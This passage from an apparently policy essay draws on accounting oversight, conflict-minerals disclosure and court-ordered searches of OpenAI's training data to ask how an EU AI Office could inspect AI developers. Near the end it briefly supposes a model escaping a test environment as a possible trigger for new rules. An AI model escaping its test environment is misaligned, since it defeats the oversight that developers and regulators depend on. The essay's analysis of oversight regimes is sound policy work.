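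The telecommunications company WorldCom admitted an even larger accounting fraud in June 2002. A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act by 423 votes to 3 in the House of Representatives and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who wilfully certify a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

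The inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024. The average audit is probably better, because the inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Even so, these figures are a reason to inspect a hired auditor's work before trusting it.

The board also needed many records that were held abroad, a problem the AI Office shares. Chinese authorities kept its inspectors out for years. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed in New York, admitted that staff had fabricated sales. Congress then passed a law requiring US exchanges to remove companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row, and later shortened this to two. The risk of losing access to the American market persuaded the Chinese authorities, who had refused earlier requests, and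 in December 2022 the board announced that it had secured full access in mainland China and Hong Kong.

The EU can make a similar threat, since a provider that withholds information risks losing access to the EU market. The Commission may find that threat harder to carry out, because withdrawing a popular AI model would disrupt every European business that had built products on it, whereas a shareholder can replace Luckin shares with others.

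### A regime that stalled

Congress added a disclosure duty on conflict minerals to the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were making money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, and campaigners wanted electronics firms and other manufacturers to stop buying from them. Companies that needed these minerals for their products had to ask where the minerals came from. If the source might be Congo or a neighbouring country, they had to investigate their suppliers and file a public report. Many reports would eventually have needed an independent audit.

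The SEC's rule first applied to 2013, and about 1,300 companies filed the next year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that two-thirds of them could not determine where their minerals came from. A phone manufacturer may be many steps removed from a mine and depends on what each supplier chooses to tell it. AI companies that buy datasets from brokers have the same difficulty.

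Business groups sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make a company state that its products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The judges saw this as compelled speech, the same objection that xAI now makes to California's law. The SEC's staff responded by requiring an audit only from companies that chose to call a product conflict-free. Very few did, so the ruling on the label also led to the loss of most of the auditing.

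In 2017 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed a basic statement on conflict minerals without investigating their suppliers. Companies still file reports, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

Some checking did develop outside the law. Industry groups audit the smelters that process the minerals, because almost all the metal passes through one of only a few hundred smelters. This works better than tracing each phone back to a mine. For AI, a comparable place to check for dangerous material might be the few large data collections that many developers download, such as Common Crawl, though a check there would miss any data a company collected itself.

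### Court-ordered inspection of training data

Copyright plaintiffs have already searched the training data of leading AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. The datasets were relevant, but OpenAI regarded them as trade secrets.

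Lawyers already had a way to handle that problem, because software companies had been showing each other source code in lawsuits for years. Under a 2024 agreement in a related case that authors brought against OpenAI, the inspection worked as follows:

1. OpenAI placed the data on a secure computer at its San Francisco office, without internet access.
2. Reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement, showed identification and signed a visitors' log.
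3. They left phones and other devices outside.
4. They could take notes on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy training data into them.

In the *Times* case, OpenAI instead provided two virtual machines, isolated computers that run as software on a larger system. Reviewers could use them to search the datasets for the newspaper's articles.

The arrangement was slow and easily disrupted. In November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folder structure, so the plaintiffs could not use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the plaintiffs had requested. The plaintiffs said they had no reason to think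 the deletion was deliberate.

A regulator could avoid this weakness by controlling the machine or requiring the company to keep an unchangeable log of every search. It could also ask for the company's own search tools, since a few visiting experts cannot easily index trillions of tokens from scratch.

Discovery can also extend beyond training data to other evidence. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, because they might show whether the model reproduced articles. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In a case that authors brought against Meta, the evidence included employees' messages about downloading pirated books. A safety official would need similar messages to learn why a company kept or removed dangerous material, although the lawyers wanted these as evidence of copying.

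This is the best example of outsiders gaining access to an AI company's files because of a copyright question. The procedure shows that a company can let outsiders search its training data without giving them a copy. OpenAI would now find it harder to tell a regulator that secure inspection is technically impossible.

The legal basis would not transfer so easily. The plaintiffs could search for their articles because they had sued over them, and a judge would probably refuse a request to search the same data for virology papers. Confidentiality orders also generally stop experts from using their findings outside the case. The AI Office would need its own authority and a separate reason to demand access to the datasets.

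Private inspection also depends on money. The *Times* spent $10.8 million on its generative AI lawsuits in 2024. A large publisher can justify that because it hopes to win damages or sell licences. Few people have a comparable financial reason to look for material on biological weapons in training data, so safety inspections would need public funding.

### When disclosure leads to inspection

Checking worked best when someone could compare a company's account with evidence the company had not written. The Commission's testers bought Temu's products, auditors began counting stock after McKesson, and the *Times* searched the datasets themselves. Conflict minerals reports, by contrast, depended on suppliers' answers, and few companies had an auditor test them. Without such evidence, fines for false statements have little effect, because a company has little reason to fear a fine for an omission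 it expects nobody to find.

Organised users of the disclosed information help a disclosure regime survive. Investors complain loudly about bad accounts, and environmental groups defended the toxics inventory when the EPA tried to weaken it. But conflict minerals reporting also had committed campaigners, and they could not replace the missing audits. China managed without independent users because the state wanted the information for itself.

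Congress responded to scandals about harm, such as Bhopal and the violence in Congo, by requiring companies to publish more. Scandals about false disclosure, such as McKesson, Enron and Luckin, led to closer inspection. If this pattern holds for AI, a model that escapes a test environment may lead to new reporting duties, while a developer caught lying about its training data would be more likely to lead to inspection. Six regimes are too few to establish the pattern, and both the DSA and China's rules included inspection without a false-disclosure scandal to prompt it.

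The choice of examples also makes growth look more common than it probably is. Securities law, for instance, is famous partly because it became so extensive. Suppose legislatures had passed 100 disclosure laws, five of which grew into inspection, and historians wrote mainly about those five and one notable failure. A reader would see growth in five of six cases, when the true rate was one in 20.

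A neighbouring part of the Dodd–Frank Act required oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they paid to governments. A court threw out the SEC's first rule in 2013, Congress cancelled the second in 2017, and the third, adopted in 2020, required less detail. Nobody has counted how many disclosure laws met similar setbacks, so the successful cases can suggest what the AI Office would need but not how likely it is to get it.
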